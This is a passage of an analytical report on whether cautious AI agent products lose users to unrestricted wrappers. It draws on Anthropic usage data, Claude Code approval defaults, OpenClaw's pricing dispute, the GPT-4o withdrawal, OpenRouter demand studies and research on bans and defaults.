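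Connecting an agent to a user's accounts has probably become easier. Five of the 13 agents support the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for attaching outside tools, and companies such as Composio sell ready-made connectors. But a working connection isn't necessarily safe. A container protects the files on a computer, but it doesn't stop an agent with permission to send email from emailing the wrong client. Whoever runs the service also has to keep its users' login credentials secure.

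Much of this work is optional for someone who only wants to remove a limit. Approval prompts, containers and risk checks all take extra code, so the easiest agent to build is usually an unrestricted one. For a programmer willing to risk his own inbox, or a criminal willing to accept some accidents, the premise that rebuilding takes little work holds up well. The loop takes almost no work to write. A competitive harness has become much easier to build, at least for coding, because models have improved and developers publish their harnesses and sell the settings they use themselves. There is no comparable evidence that reliability and security have become easy to achieve, and an ordinary user of the drafting assistant would need both before handing over a mailbox.

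## How a product's design changes the use of the same model

If ordinary users are slow to trust an outside agent with their mailboxes, a cautious product will mostly affect the people who stay with it. That effect could still be small if those people would have read every draft without the app requiring it.

Anthropic has published a lot of data on how a product's design changes the use of a model, because it sells the same models in several products and studies how people use each one. It last updated its Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude, in June 2026.

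### Claude Code and chat

For the June edition, Anthropic compared its coding agent, Claude Code, with a group that combined ordinary chat and Cowork, another of its agent products. The company rated how much each conversation left to Claude's judgement, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Translations and calculations scored low because the request determines most of the answer. Apps, games and presentations scored high because Claude has to choose among many possible versions.

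Average autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. That is less than a tenth of the scale's length, too small a shift to count as a move from supervised to unsupervised work. But the gap appeared in 26 of the 31 kinds of output that Anthropic compared, and for scripts and code snippets it was 0.53 points.

Averages like these can differ because people use Claude Code to make different things, or because they make the same things with less direction. Anthropic attributes about two-thirds of the gap, or roughly 0.25 points, to people delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest to differences in what people make. For example, requests for blog posts were similar across the products, but the median conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, and a single prompt in Claude Code.

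Claude Code also tends to run on better models. Opus, Anthropic's most capable class, handled 54% of its sessions but only 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork. Among conversations using the cheaper Sonnet models, autonomy was still 0.26 points higher in Claude Code, and Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. Some of that gap may come from the mix of outputs. If the mix accounts for a third of this gap too, about 0.17 points remain. Combining Cowork with chat probably makes the gap look smaller, since Cowork is also an agent.

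The scale also doesn't measure whether a person approves the model's work. Someone can request a blog post in one prompt and read every word before publishing it, while someone else spends 13 rounds on a post that a program then publishes without anyone's approval. The June figures suggest that people leave more decisions to the model in Claude Code, but they may check the results just as carefully.

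### Automation in chat and through the API

Earlier editions of the Anthropic Economic Index sorted conversations into automation, where a person hands over a task with little further input, and augmentation, where a person works with the model, learns from it or asks it for feedback. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that 77% of business use through the API was automation, compared with about 50% of chat use.

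Many API customers are firms whose programs send the requests with nobody present to have a conversation, so the 77% may not show what people do once a product's limits are gone, as a supporter of the wrapper argument might claim. Automation is also a broader category than it sounds, because it includes what Anthropic calls feedback loops, such as a request to edit an email followed by a request to make it more casual. Someone who corrects the drafting assistant's reply twice could therefore count as automating the task, even though she has read at least two drafts.

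Between the first edition of the Anthropic Economic Index and August 2025, the share of chat conversations in which people handed over a complete task rose from 27% to 39%. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) then found that total automation in chat had fallen four percentage points to 45% by November 2025, while augmentation had risen to 52%. It suggested that new features, including file creation and memory across conversations, might have encouraged people to work alongside Claude. If so, the product changed how much people delegated without restricting anyone.

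But a four-point fall is hard to interpret, because changing the model that classifies the conversations can move the figure by the same amount. Anthropic uses Claude models for this, and it replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 for the September 2025 edition. Appel and colleagues ran both classifiers on the August data and got an automation figure of 49% with the new one and 45% with the old one.

In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that augmentation had risen slightly again in chat and that automation had fallen sharply in API traffic. By then, a large share of the API sample came from Claude Code, which splits a coding job into small requests that the classifier labels separately. The fall in automation may therefore reflect a change in which programs were in the sample. Because Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, the API sample also no longer isolates outside programs.

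The API traffic does include work like the drafting assistant's. Office and administrative tasks made up 13% of it in November 2025, up three percentage points from August. Appel and colleagues took this as a sign that businesses were automating routine work such as email management.

### The approval default in Claude Code

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users have to approve Claude Code's actions manually by default. Staufer and colleagues describe Claude Code as read-only at first, so the approval prompts cover steps such as editing a file or running a command. Users who tire of the prompts can turn on full auto-approve.

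People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of them, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users therefore kept the cautious setting much less often, but even they did not turn on full auto-approve in most of their sessions.

It is unclear how much of this the default caused, because every new user started with manual approval and no group started with auto-approve for comparison. Some of the people who kept the prompts would have chosen them anyway. Anthropic suggests that part of the later shift came from users adjusting the product to preferences they already had, which would mean the default delayed their use of auto-approve.

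The rise from 20% to 40% may also exaggerate how much any one person changed. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its findings on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. People who use a coding agent that heavily may have favored auto-approve from the start.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic sees this as a change in supervision, from approving each step to watching and stepping in, though it acknowledges that experienced users may have been attempting harder tasks. Stepping in works less well for email than for code, because once the agent has sent a message, it is too late to interrupt.

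The longest turns provide some evidence that models alone do not determine autonomy. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic would have expected a jump at each model release if better models were the only cause, but the growth was smooth. It concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. Most turns were far shorter, with a median of about 45 seconds. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter while the number of users was doubling.

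Claude's own pauses also limited its autonomy. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these pauses it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Anthropic trains Claude to ask such questions, so other programs that use the model may also get some of this caution. However, features of Claude Code may also have affected how often it paused.

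Keeping the approval prompt doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026), a blog post that also draws on Anthropic's data, gives 97% for single commands and reports that users were more willing to reject a plan covering several steps. Neither rate proves that users were careless, because a careful user would also approve 97 out of 100 commands if only three were bad. A researcher could test whether users pay attention by mixing harmful commands in with ordinary ones and counting how many users catch them.

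A permission setting may also give users less control than it appears to. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. Claude and OpenAI's Codex asked the user by default, but both also appeared to have an AI system review some actions. Users of the Claude chatbot could mark a tool "Needs approval", but they could not turn off the automatic review without giving up the tool. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser. Two products that both ask by default can therefore give users different amounts of control.

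### What outside programs do without a default

Programs built on the API do not inherit Claude Code's prompts. Anthropic also had Claude estimate how each call was supervised in a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. About 80% seemed to come from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a human in the loop in some way.

If the 73% figure is roughly right, most use of outside agents involves some human supervision, even though any programmer could have left it out. This counts against the wrapper argument, because someone who leaves the drafting assistant may switch to a wrapper that also requires approval before sending.

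However, the figure is an upper bound. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. For example, when a program was moderating a customer's message, Claude could mistake the customer for someone directing the agent. Anthropic could also miss people who review the output later.

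The sample counts tool calls, not agents, so one long coding job can outweigh many short email jobs. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls. Humans were involved in 67% of calls for the most complex tasks and 87% for the simplest. According to Anthropic, this is because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

Only 0.8% of the calls seemed irreversible, a category that includes emailing a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. Claude rated one group of calls, which sent meeting reminders automatically, 7.6 out of 10 for autonomy and only 1.7 for risk. Agents much like the one that wrote to Maria about Thursday are evidently in use.

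### People choose the product that suits the task

Anthropic did not assign users to its products, so none of these comparisons can separate the effect of design from the effect of selection. Someone who knows what a blog post should say may open Claude Code and give one instruction, while someone still working out the argument may open a chat. The number of rounds would then differ even if neither product had changed anyone's behaviour.

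Some notation shows what is missing. For each session, let *A*<sub>1</sub> be the autonomy that a person would give Claude for a task in Claude Code, and *A*<sub>0</sub> the autonomy that the same person would give it for the same task in chat. Write E[ · | Code] for the average over sessions that took place in Claude Code, and E[ · | chat] for the average over those that took place in chat. Then

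E[*A*<sub>1</sub> | Code] − E[*A*<sub>0</sub> | chat] = E[*A*<sub>1</sub> − *A*<sub>0</sub> | Code] + (E[*A*<sub>0</sub> | Code] − E[*A*<sub>0</sub> | chat]).

The left side is the gap that Anthropic observed. On the right, the average of *A*<sub>1</sub> − *A*<sub>0</sub> is the effect of the design, and the difference in round brackets is selection, the gap that would have existed if everyone had used chat. If the gap is 0.37 and Claude Code's users would have given Claude 0.3 points more autonomy than other people even in chat, the design accounts for only 0.07. Nobody can observe *A*<sub>0</sub> for a session that took place in Claude Code, so usage data cannot separate the design's effect from selection.

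If the gap in delegation came entirely from selection, with people who delegate more choosing Claude Code, then replacing Claude Code with a chat window would not make its users delegate any less. The chat window would not limit delegation even if every user stayed, so the wrapper argument's conclusion would be right, but for a reason unrelated to wrappers.

There are clear signs that the products attract different people and tasks. In the June edition, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. Claude Code's share of women's sessions was 6.3 percentage points lower than its share of men's, and women's automation share was 7.3 points lower, even after Anthropic adjusted for occupation. In the January edition, as summarised in Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), Claude succeeded half the time on API tasks that would take a person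 about 3.5 hours, but in chat it did so on tasks that would take about 19 hours. One reason is that people bring tasks to chat that they expect Claude to manage. Another is that they break up large tasks and correct Claude along the way, which the design of chat makes easy.

Comparing similar outputs, as Anthropic did with blog posts, reduces the selection problem but does not remove it. A marketing department ordering a routine product announcement and a man writing about his mother's illness are both producing blog posts, but the man would probably want more rounds than the department in any product.

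Experienced users' habits also differ between products. In chat, according to Anthropic, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand over whole tasks. In Claude Code, experienced users turned on auto-approve more often. The two designs may teach different habits. But Anthropic's data leave out people who stopped using the product, so those still using chat after six months may be the ones who like going back and forth.

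### Two maths tutors built on GPT-4

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by deciding who gets which product. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports such an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. The two tools it tested used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.

GPT Base resembled the ordinary ChatGPT interface. GPT Tutor looked similar, but its prompts included material from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers. According to Knowledge at Wharton, two groups of students each used one of the tools during practice sessions, while a third group had only traditional resources such as textbooks. The sessions covered about 15% of the maths curriculum in each of three grades. The students then took a test without AI.

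| Group | Practice results, compared with no AI | Test results, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | Most of the harm avoided |

If the students without AI had averaged 60 marks on the test, a result 17% worse would be about 50. Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch", getting answers from it during practice and so learning less.

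GPT Tutor's safeguard was in its prompts, so it was as easy to remove as the mathematics chatbot's template, but it made a large difference to students who had no reason or opportunity to delete it. Even a limit that is easy to remove can have a large effect on people who keep using the product.

The trial does not show that the restriction alone caused GPT Tutor's results, because GPT Tutor also had the teachers' material. A tutor with that material and no rule against giving answers might have raised practice scores just as much. The researchers would have needed a fourth group using that tool to separate the two effects. Still, the practice scores show that a restricted product can be more useful than an unrestricted one if its makers improve it in other ways, which gives users less reason to leave.

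Students in the experiment also could not switch to GPT Base during the sessions if they tired of hints. The trial therefore measures the direct effect of the design but not leakage to other chatbots. At home, where they could easily open an ordinary chatbot, many of the same students might have asked it for the answers. The outcome it measured was learning, and a design that stops students from copying may not change other behavior, such as whether office workers read their email.

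Other research on education is less clear. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of earlier studies, found no statistically significant difference in learning between AI platforms or between model versions. But comparing platforms mostly means comparing brands, and products from different brands can all give away the answers. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* studied a mentoring system that barred the AI from supplying answers, and suggested that the system's value might depend less on the model than on the teaching methods and rules around it. That agrees with the Turkish trial, but it is an interpretation, since the study did not measure the model's effect against that of the methods and rules.

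### Search engines and their defaults

Search engines allow a test closer to the approval setting, because people can change a default whenever they like. *An engine not a camera* (2024) describes an experiment that rearranged Google's results and recorded how often people clicked on each position. The clicks changed with the arrangement, even though the search engine was the same throughout.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, studied the default itself. They recruited 2,354 desktop computer users in the United States and recorded their searches through a browser extension for up to two months after the first survey. They randomly assigned participants to a control group or one of three treatments. The table gives the results for people who initially used Google.

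| Treatment | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Asked people to choose a default search engine | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Default change | Paid $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left people alone | 81% accepted, and Bing's share among them was 46% after two months |
| Switch bonus | Paid $10 to make Bing the default for 14 days, then asked people to choose | 58% switched, and 33% of those kept Bing |

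Almost nobody chose Bing when asked, but people who had accepted it as a default for two days still used it for 46% of their searches two months later. Its share of their searches had fallen from 100% to 66% after one week and 60% after two. If those who refused the $10 stayed with Google, Bing's share across the whole group was about 37% after two months.

When Allcott and colleagues asked people why they had kept Bing, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or had been too lazy to. The default therefore worked partly by letting people try a product they had underrated. Using a model of the results, the researchers estimate that switching costs are close to zero, but that 34% of users are persistently inattentive and might not switch even if they strongly preferred the other search engine.

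An approval prompt is harder to ignore than a search default. A person can go weeks without thinking about the default, but a coding agent that asks before each command reminds its user of the setting every few minutes, which may be one reason so many people turn the prompts off. A missing feature is easy to overlook, like the search default. If a mail assistant saves drafts and never mentions automatic sending, an inattentive user has little reason to look for that feature, so leaving it out could remain effective for longer than a prompt that people can disable.

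People may also care less about which search engine they use than about whether they have to supervise software. In Allcott and colleagues' model, the median Chrome user would need to be paid only $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks. Someone who has to approve 200 commands a day might pay much more than that to avoid it, in which case the default's effect would fade faster. The study's participants also came from an online survey panel and had more education and higher incomes than American adults overall.

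Defaults that work through inattention can make users worse off. Allcott and colleagues estimate that making Bing the default on every browser would raise its market share by 39 percentage points but leave consumers worse off by $73 each per year, because many would keep using a search engine they liked less. When they modelled a delayed choice, in which people start with Bing and later have to pick a search engine, Google's share fell by 15 points and consumers were about as well off as before.

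A company could try a delayed choice by requiring approval prompts for a user's first two weeks and then asking whether to keep them. If it let a random group of new users choose on the first day instead, it could learn how many people come to value reading the drafts and how many only put up with it until they could stop.

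## Who leaves a restricted product, and at what cost

No AI company seems to have published the figures needed to calculate a leakage rate for any of its products. But companies and governments have sometimes withdrawn a product, a price or a website, and outsiders have recorded part of what people did next.

### OpenClaw and the price of an outside agent

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the agent now called OpenClaw in November 2025 as a side project. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026), he wanted to see what would happen if a model had lasting memory, tools, and a way to message its user through apps such as WhatsApp. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and works with models from several companies, though Steinberger first built it around Claude. He dropped an earlier name, Clawdbot, in late January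 2026 after Anthropic complained that it sounded too much like Claude.

By 2 March OpenClaw had 247,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. A star is only a bookmark, and estimates of actual use vary widely. The Next Web put the number of running copies at more than 135,000 in early April. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to classify agents, lists more than 500,000 for the same month, along with over 3 million monthly users. It also warns that OpenClaw's popularity on GitHub did not mean businesses had adopted it.

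Many users ran OpenClaw on a Claude subscription. Subscribers pay a flat $20 to $200 a month for use up to certain limits, while API customers pay for every token. On 3 April 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code at Anthropic, announced that from the next day subscriptions would no longer cover outside harnesses such as OpenClaw. In an email to subscribers, quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), Anthropic blamed the "outsized strain" these tools put on its systems. Steinberger and the investor Dave Morin had tried to talk the company out of the change and got it delayed by a week.

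Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* reported that people could still run OpenClaw on any Claude model if they paid by the token, through the API or as "extra usage" on top of their subscription. Anthropic gave subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's fee and offered discounts of up to 30% on usage bought in advance. The flat subscription fee still covered Claude Code.

The Next Web reported that heavy users had been paying less than a fifth of what the same use would cost through the API, and that some expected their bills to rise by 10 to 50 times. It did not explain how those increases were calculated. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, an analyst who used OpenClaw for coding, reviewing documents and summarising large archives found that metered use would cost $25 to $50 a day. Over 30 days that is $750 to $1,500, compared with $200 for the top subscription.

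The analyst first looked into running a model at home, but a suitable Apple computer was on back order for about five months. A colleague suggested OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of models through one API. The analyst kept OpenClaw as the agent but used OpenRouter to redirect its requests from Claude to Kimi 2.5, a cheaper model, which cut costs to about a twentieth. The analyst also kept the Claude subscription for serious coding, so Anthropic did not lose a subscriber.

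OpenAI had hired Steinberger in February, and after the announcement one of its employees, Thibault Sottiaux, hinted that the company would welcome OpenClaw users, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026). Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's features and then shutting out open-source software, but he also credited Cherny with softening the change. Cherny had contributed code that made OpenClaw cheaper to run on the API.

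Subscribers got around the restriction by running OpenClaw through Claude Code, using a command meant for running Claude Code without a person at the keyboard. In May, Anthropic announced a plan that would have closed this route. From 15 June, outside agents would have drawn on a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200, charged at API rates. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) quotes one programmer's estimate that this would cut people's usage to a twenty-fifth of its previous level.

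Anthropic paused the plan on the day it was due to start. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) suggests that the company feared losing customers while OpenAI was considering price cuts. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirms that use by third-party apps still counts towards subscription limits. By November, OpenClaw's documentation page *Anthropic* listed both the API and a Claude login as working ways to access Claude, and subscriptions from OpenAI and three Chinese companies as alternatives.

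So Anthropic had raised the price of running outside agents on its model without prohibiting them, and the reason it gave was capacity, not caution. The people affected had already chosen an unrestricted agent, so we can't tell from the episode how many people leave a cautious product. But it illustrates a cost that the wrapper argument tends to leave out. Writing a harness may be cheap, but someone has to pay for the model every time the harness runs, and a developer can charge outsiders several times what it charges users of its own products. Anthropic's power to do this was limited because users could switch to a rival model by changing a setting. For the Forrester analyst, the price rise reduced the use of Claude in the agent but not the use of the agent itself.

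Usage data from before and after April would show how common that response was, but the public figures cover only the later period. OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* listed the ten models that OpenClaw users sent the most tokens to in a month of late 2026. None was a Claude model. The ten processed about 11.9 trillion tokens, more than half of them on a model from the Chinese company StepFun. In April, The Decoder had guessed that Anthropic handled most of OpenClaw's traffic. But OpenRouter counts only the requests that pass through it, so its list omits anyone who runs OpenClaw on a Claude subscription or buys directly from Anthropic. The two sources therefore don't establish that users left Claude.

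Some OpenClaw users would probably have moved to cheaper models even if Anthropic had not changed its subscriptions, because the wider market was changing too. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) estimates that models from Chinese open-source developers rose from about 2% of all OpenRouter usage in mid-2025 to more than 50% by June 2026.

### GPT-4o after it left ChatGPT

The withdrawal of GPT-4o looks more like the situation the wrapper argument describes, because OpenAI's own product, ChatGPT, lost a model that was still available through the API. GPT-4o was an older model with devoted users who liked its conversational warmth. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days after they complained. OpenAI removed it again on 13 February 2026.

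OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, and OpenAI o4-mini in ChatGPT* (2026) that the API would not change for the time being. A few days later, under an earlier notice, it removed from the API a separate version of GPT-4o that had tracked the one in ChatGPT. Programmers could still use the standard GPT-4o, so anyone who missed the model could keep talking to it through a wrapper.

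OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. In a product with 800 million users, that would be 800,000 people, enough users for many wrappers. But nobody seems to have published how many of them moved to the API, so this is only an upper limit on the number who might have followed the model there.

The 0.1% figure is also a poor measure of how many people liked GPT-4o. By then, people had to pay and pick the model from a menu, and many who would have used it as a default may have given up or got used to its successor. A wrapper would have given the most devoted users the same model but not their saved conversations. They were also attached to a particular personality, which differs from wanting software to act unsupervised. An office worker who would like her routine email to be sent automatically may be much less willing than those users to set up an API account.

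### Demand for models on OpenRouter

Economists have used OpenRouter's public statistics to study how programmers choose between models. Switching models there takes very little work, so the data should show how much programmers switch when switching is easiest. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) collected daily usage for 249 models between 11 January and 11 April 2025 and examined how usage changed around three model releases.

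When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell as the new model replaced it. Use of rivals such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek showed no obvious change. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and later Gemini 2.5 Pro, people adopted both within weeks, but no competing model visibly lost traffic. Fradkin concludes that some new models replace old ones while others expand the market.

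The growth of an unrestricted agent is weak evidence that people have left a restricted product. OpenClaw's 3 million monthly users may include many who would never have asked a chat assistant to run their calendar. Counting all of them as displaced would overstate the share who moved.

Fradkin cautions that the method assumes nothing else important happened around each release, and a single large app joining OpenRouter could break that assumption. Gemini 2.5 Pro was free at first, with a cap on how much anyone could use it. OpenRouter's traffic also came disproportionately from coding and role-playing apps.

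A larger study, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), has replaced this one and adds data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. It found that open-source models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence but never had much more than 30% of the tokens. Most customers therefore did not take the cheaper substitute. Benchmarks may have missed real differences in quality, or customers may have been slow to change. According to Sacra's figures, the cheap models' share of OpenRouter's usage rose above half within months, which suggests that slowness was part of the reason and that a leakage rate that is low one year may not stay low the next.

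Two estimates suggest that a lower price draws only some users away from the alternatives. *State of AI* (2026), which analysed 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that a model that costs 10% less than another tends to have only 0.5–0.7% more usage. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same model. When one host cut its price by 10% relative to the others, its traffic rose by slightly more than 10%. People therefore seem to respond far more to price when the product is identical. But if switching hosts had been effortless and the hosts otherwise alike, the cheapest would have taken nearly all the traffic. Difficulty in switching may not explain all of that shortfall, because hosts also differ in speed and reliability and the estimate covers only short-run changes.

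Using several models at once is common. Fradkin found that the coding apps Cline and Roo Code both sent large amounts of traffic to Claude and Gemini. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. For most of these firms, over 90% of their use still went to a single model, which suggests they were mainly trying out the others. Even so, a firm that has already tested a second model can move to it quickly if the first becomes expensive or restrictive.

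All of these studies measure movement between models. They are better evidence of what would happen if one API provider banned unsupervised email than of whether a user of the drafting assistant would install an agent.

### A ban, an age check and a firewall

Three studies from outside or on the edge of the AI market measured what people did when a government blocked something they could still get another way.

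Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable in the country from the end of March 2023 until 28 April. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the hourly GitHub output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe, more than 8,000 people in all. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Searches for tools that bypass internet blocks rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that people quickly found ways around the ban and lost some working time doing so.

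Some programmers may have gone back to working without ChatGPT, so the recovery does not prove that everybody regained access. The first result has not held up very well either. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same researchers, used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that the ban briefly raised the output of less experienced programmers, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. If losing ChatGPT helped some people, they had less reason to get round the ban.

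The study applies better to developers, who know how to disguise their location, than to the drafting assistant's ordinary users. An Italian who got past the block also returned to the same ChatGPT, with the same account and history, whereas a person who leaves the drafting assistant has to learn to use a new product and decide whether to trust it.

The second study, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025), examined US state laws that require pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. It compared Google searches in states with such laws to a weighted combination of states without them. In the three months after a law took effect, searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%. Searches for the largest site that did not comply rose by 48.1%, and searches for virtual private networks, which can make a visitor appear to be in another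 state, rose by 23.6%.

At first sight, this looks like a leakage rate of almost 1. But the percentages have different bases. If *A* is the number of searches for the complying site before the law and *B* the number for the other site, the share of lost searches that reappeared at the other site is

0.481*B* / 0.51*A* ≈ 0.94 × *B*/*A*.

If the other site started with half as many searches, the rate would be about 0.47. Including the virtual private networks or visits to smaller sites could raise it. Searches are also an imperfect measure of visits, since regular visitors may type in the address instead.

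This is probably close to the worst case for a cautious company. The substitute was free and nearly identical, and people could switch without installing anything or transferring data. The legal version also asked people to identify themselves on a site that many would rather visit anonymously, which is a stronger reason to leave than having to press Send. If leakage was well below 1 even there, it would probably be lower for an email assistant. The study cannot establish whether leakage was that low, because that depends on *B*/*A*.

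Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, came closest to removing the barriers to an unrestricted alternative. They gave a random group of university students in Beijing free access to a tool that bypasses China's internet censorship, and followed about 1,800 students over 18 months. Nearly half of those offered the tool never used it. Almost none of those who used it spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

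The students mostly had little interest in the blocked news, at least at first. The price had not held them back, so switching costs do not explain the result. Chen and Yang then encouraged some of the students to visit foreign news sites, for example by rewarding correct answers to quizzes on what the sites had reported. These students kept reading the sites after the rewards stopped, and some became willing to pay for access.

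Both halves of the result apply to wrappers. Free and unrestricted software can go unused if people don't see what they would gain from it, which would mean a small *N* in the leakage formula. But publicity can create lasting demand, and OpenClaw had plenty of publicity. The comparison has limits, because the students had grown up under censorship, which can itself make people less curious about what it hides, while most office workers have at least heard of automatic email.

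### Switching costs for users and for developers

Ordinary users can easily move between the big chat assistants. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. In the previous month, 86% had used ChatGPT and 77% had used Gemini, so at least 63% had used both. About four in five had tried a second assistant, but only 43% relied on different assistants for different kinds of task.

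*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a smaller survey of 237 people, found that only 17.6% used a single platform and interpreted this as evidence of low switching costs. The figure could equally mean that people add assistants without giving any up. The distinction matters for measuring leakage, because a user can keep the drafting assistant for important letters and have OpenClaw answer everything else. The cautious company would still count her as an active user, just as Anthropic would still count the Forrester analyst, even though most of her email is now sent without her reading it.

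Users are reluctant to lose what an assistant has learned about them. *One Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an interview with a man who used Gemini for his hobbies because it already knew how much he liked birds. He thought he could spend a day teaching Claude the same things but found the idea "just too annoying". *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists conversation history, and the personalisation built on it, among the barriers to switching that protect American AI companies from cheaper rivals.

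Moving to an outside agent takes more effort than switching between chat apps, and it can cost more. The user has to install it, connect it to a mailbox, choose a model and possibly pay by the token, with no fixed limit on the monthly bill. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned early on that the program was too dangerous for anyone who could not use a command line. Later versions are easier to install. The surveys don't cover moving back, but an agent with months of accumulated memory could become as hard to leave as Gemini was for one user.

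Developers seldom lose a personal history when they change the model behind a product, but established businesses still rarely switch providers. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), 11% of enterprise teams changed model provider in the past year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a company they already used. Firms more often add a second provider than replace the first.

But when a developer does move, everyone who uses its product moves too. The start-up Lindy reportedly switched all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek because of the difference in cost. Its customers did not have to compare models, open accounts or copy their data. A rule in one company's API therefore has to hold back relatively few people, each of whom can take thousands of users elsewhere, while a limit in a consumer product has to work on many people who mostly decide for themselves whether to switch.

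### How much use each route carries

A product's share of users for some tasks can be very different from its share overall. Zou asked people which assistant they mainly used.

| Assistant | Main assistant overall | Main assistant for coding |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 58% | 39% |
| Gemini | 25% | 15% |
| Claude | 7% | 33% |

If only Anthropic adopted an approval prompt, it would reach few people's main assistant but a third of coding tasks, where agents are most developed. If all three companies adopted the same prompt, it would cover about nine in ten users. Fewer than 5% of respondents mainly used Microsoft's Copilot or Perplexity, which depend at least partly on other companies' models. Zou, who works for a company called Profound, recruited respondents online and did not ask about agents such as OpenClaw. Still, the survey suggests that most ordinary users deal directly with a model's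 developer.

By volume, APIs look far more important. At its developer conference in October 2025, OpenAI said that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, that 4 million developers had built something with its models, and that its API processed 6 billion tokens a minute. That is about 260 trillion tokens a month. OpenAI did not give a token figure for ChatGPT, so the two routes cannot be compared directly. At that rate, OpenAI's API would process as many tokens in about 12 days as OpenRouter did in all of 2025, so the OpenRouter studies cover only a small share of API use.

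Revenue figures are also inconclusive. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* puts business spending on generative AI at $37 billion in 2025, including $19 billion on applications, a category that combines the developers' own products with those of outside firms. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that business spending on API access more than doubled in the first half of 2025, from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion.

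These numbers allow a very rough estimate of how much leakage OpenClaw could account for. Suppose all 3 million of its monthly users had come from ChatGPT's 800 million, and that ChatGPT offered no comparable autonomy. The next table shows what share of interested users would have moved, depending on how many were interested. The last column shows what multiple of average use each mover would need for the leakage rate to reach 1.

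| Share of ChatGPT users who want the autonomy | Number of people (*N*) | Share who moved (*m*) | Use per mover needed for no net effect (*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 million | 0.375 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 40 million | 0.075 | 13 |
| 20% | 160 million | 0.019 | 53 |

The calculation overstates the share of users who moved, because many OpenClaw users came from other products or would not have wanted an agent inside ChatGPT. It also leaves out every other wrapper, which has the opposite effect. The user count comes from a source that gives almost four times as many running copies as The Next Web does.

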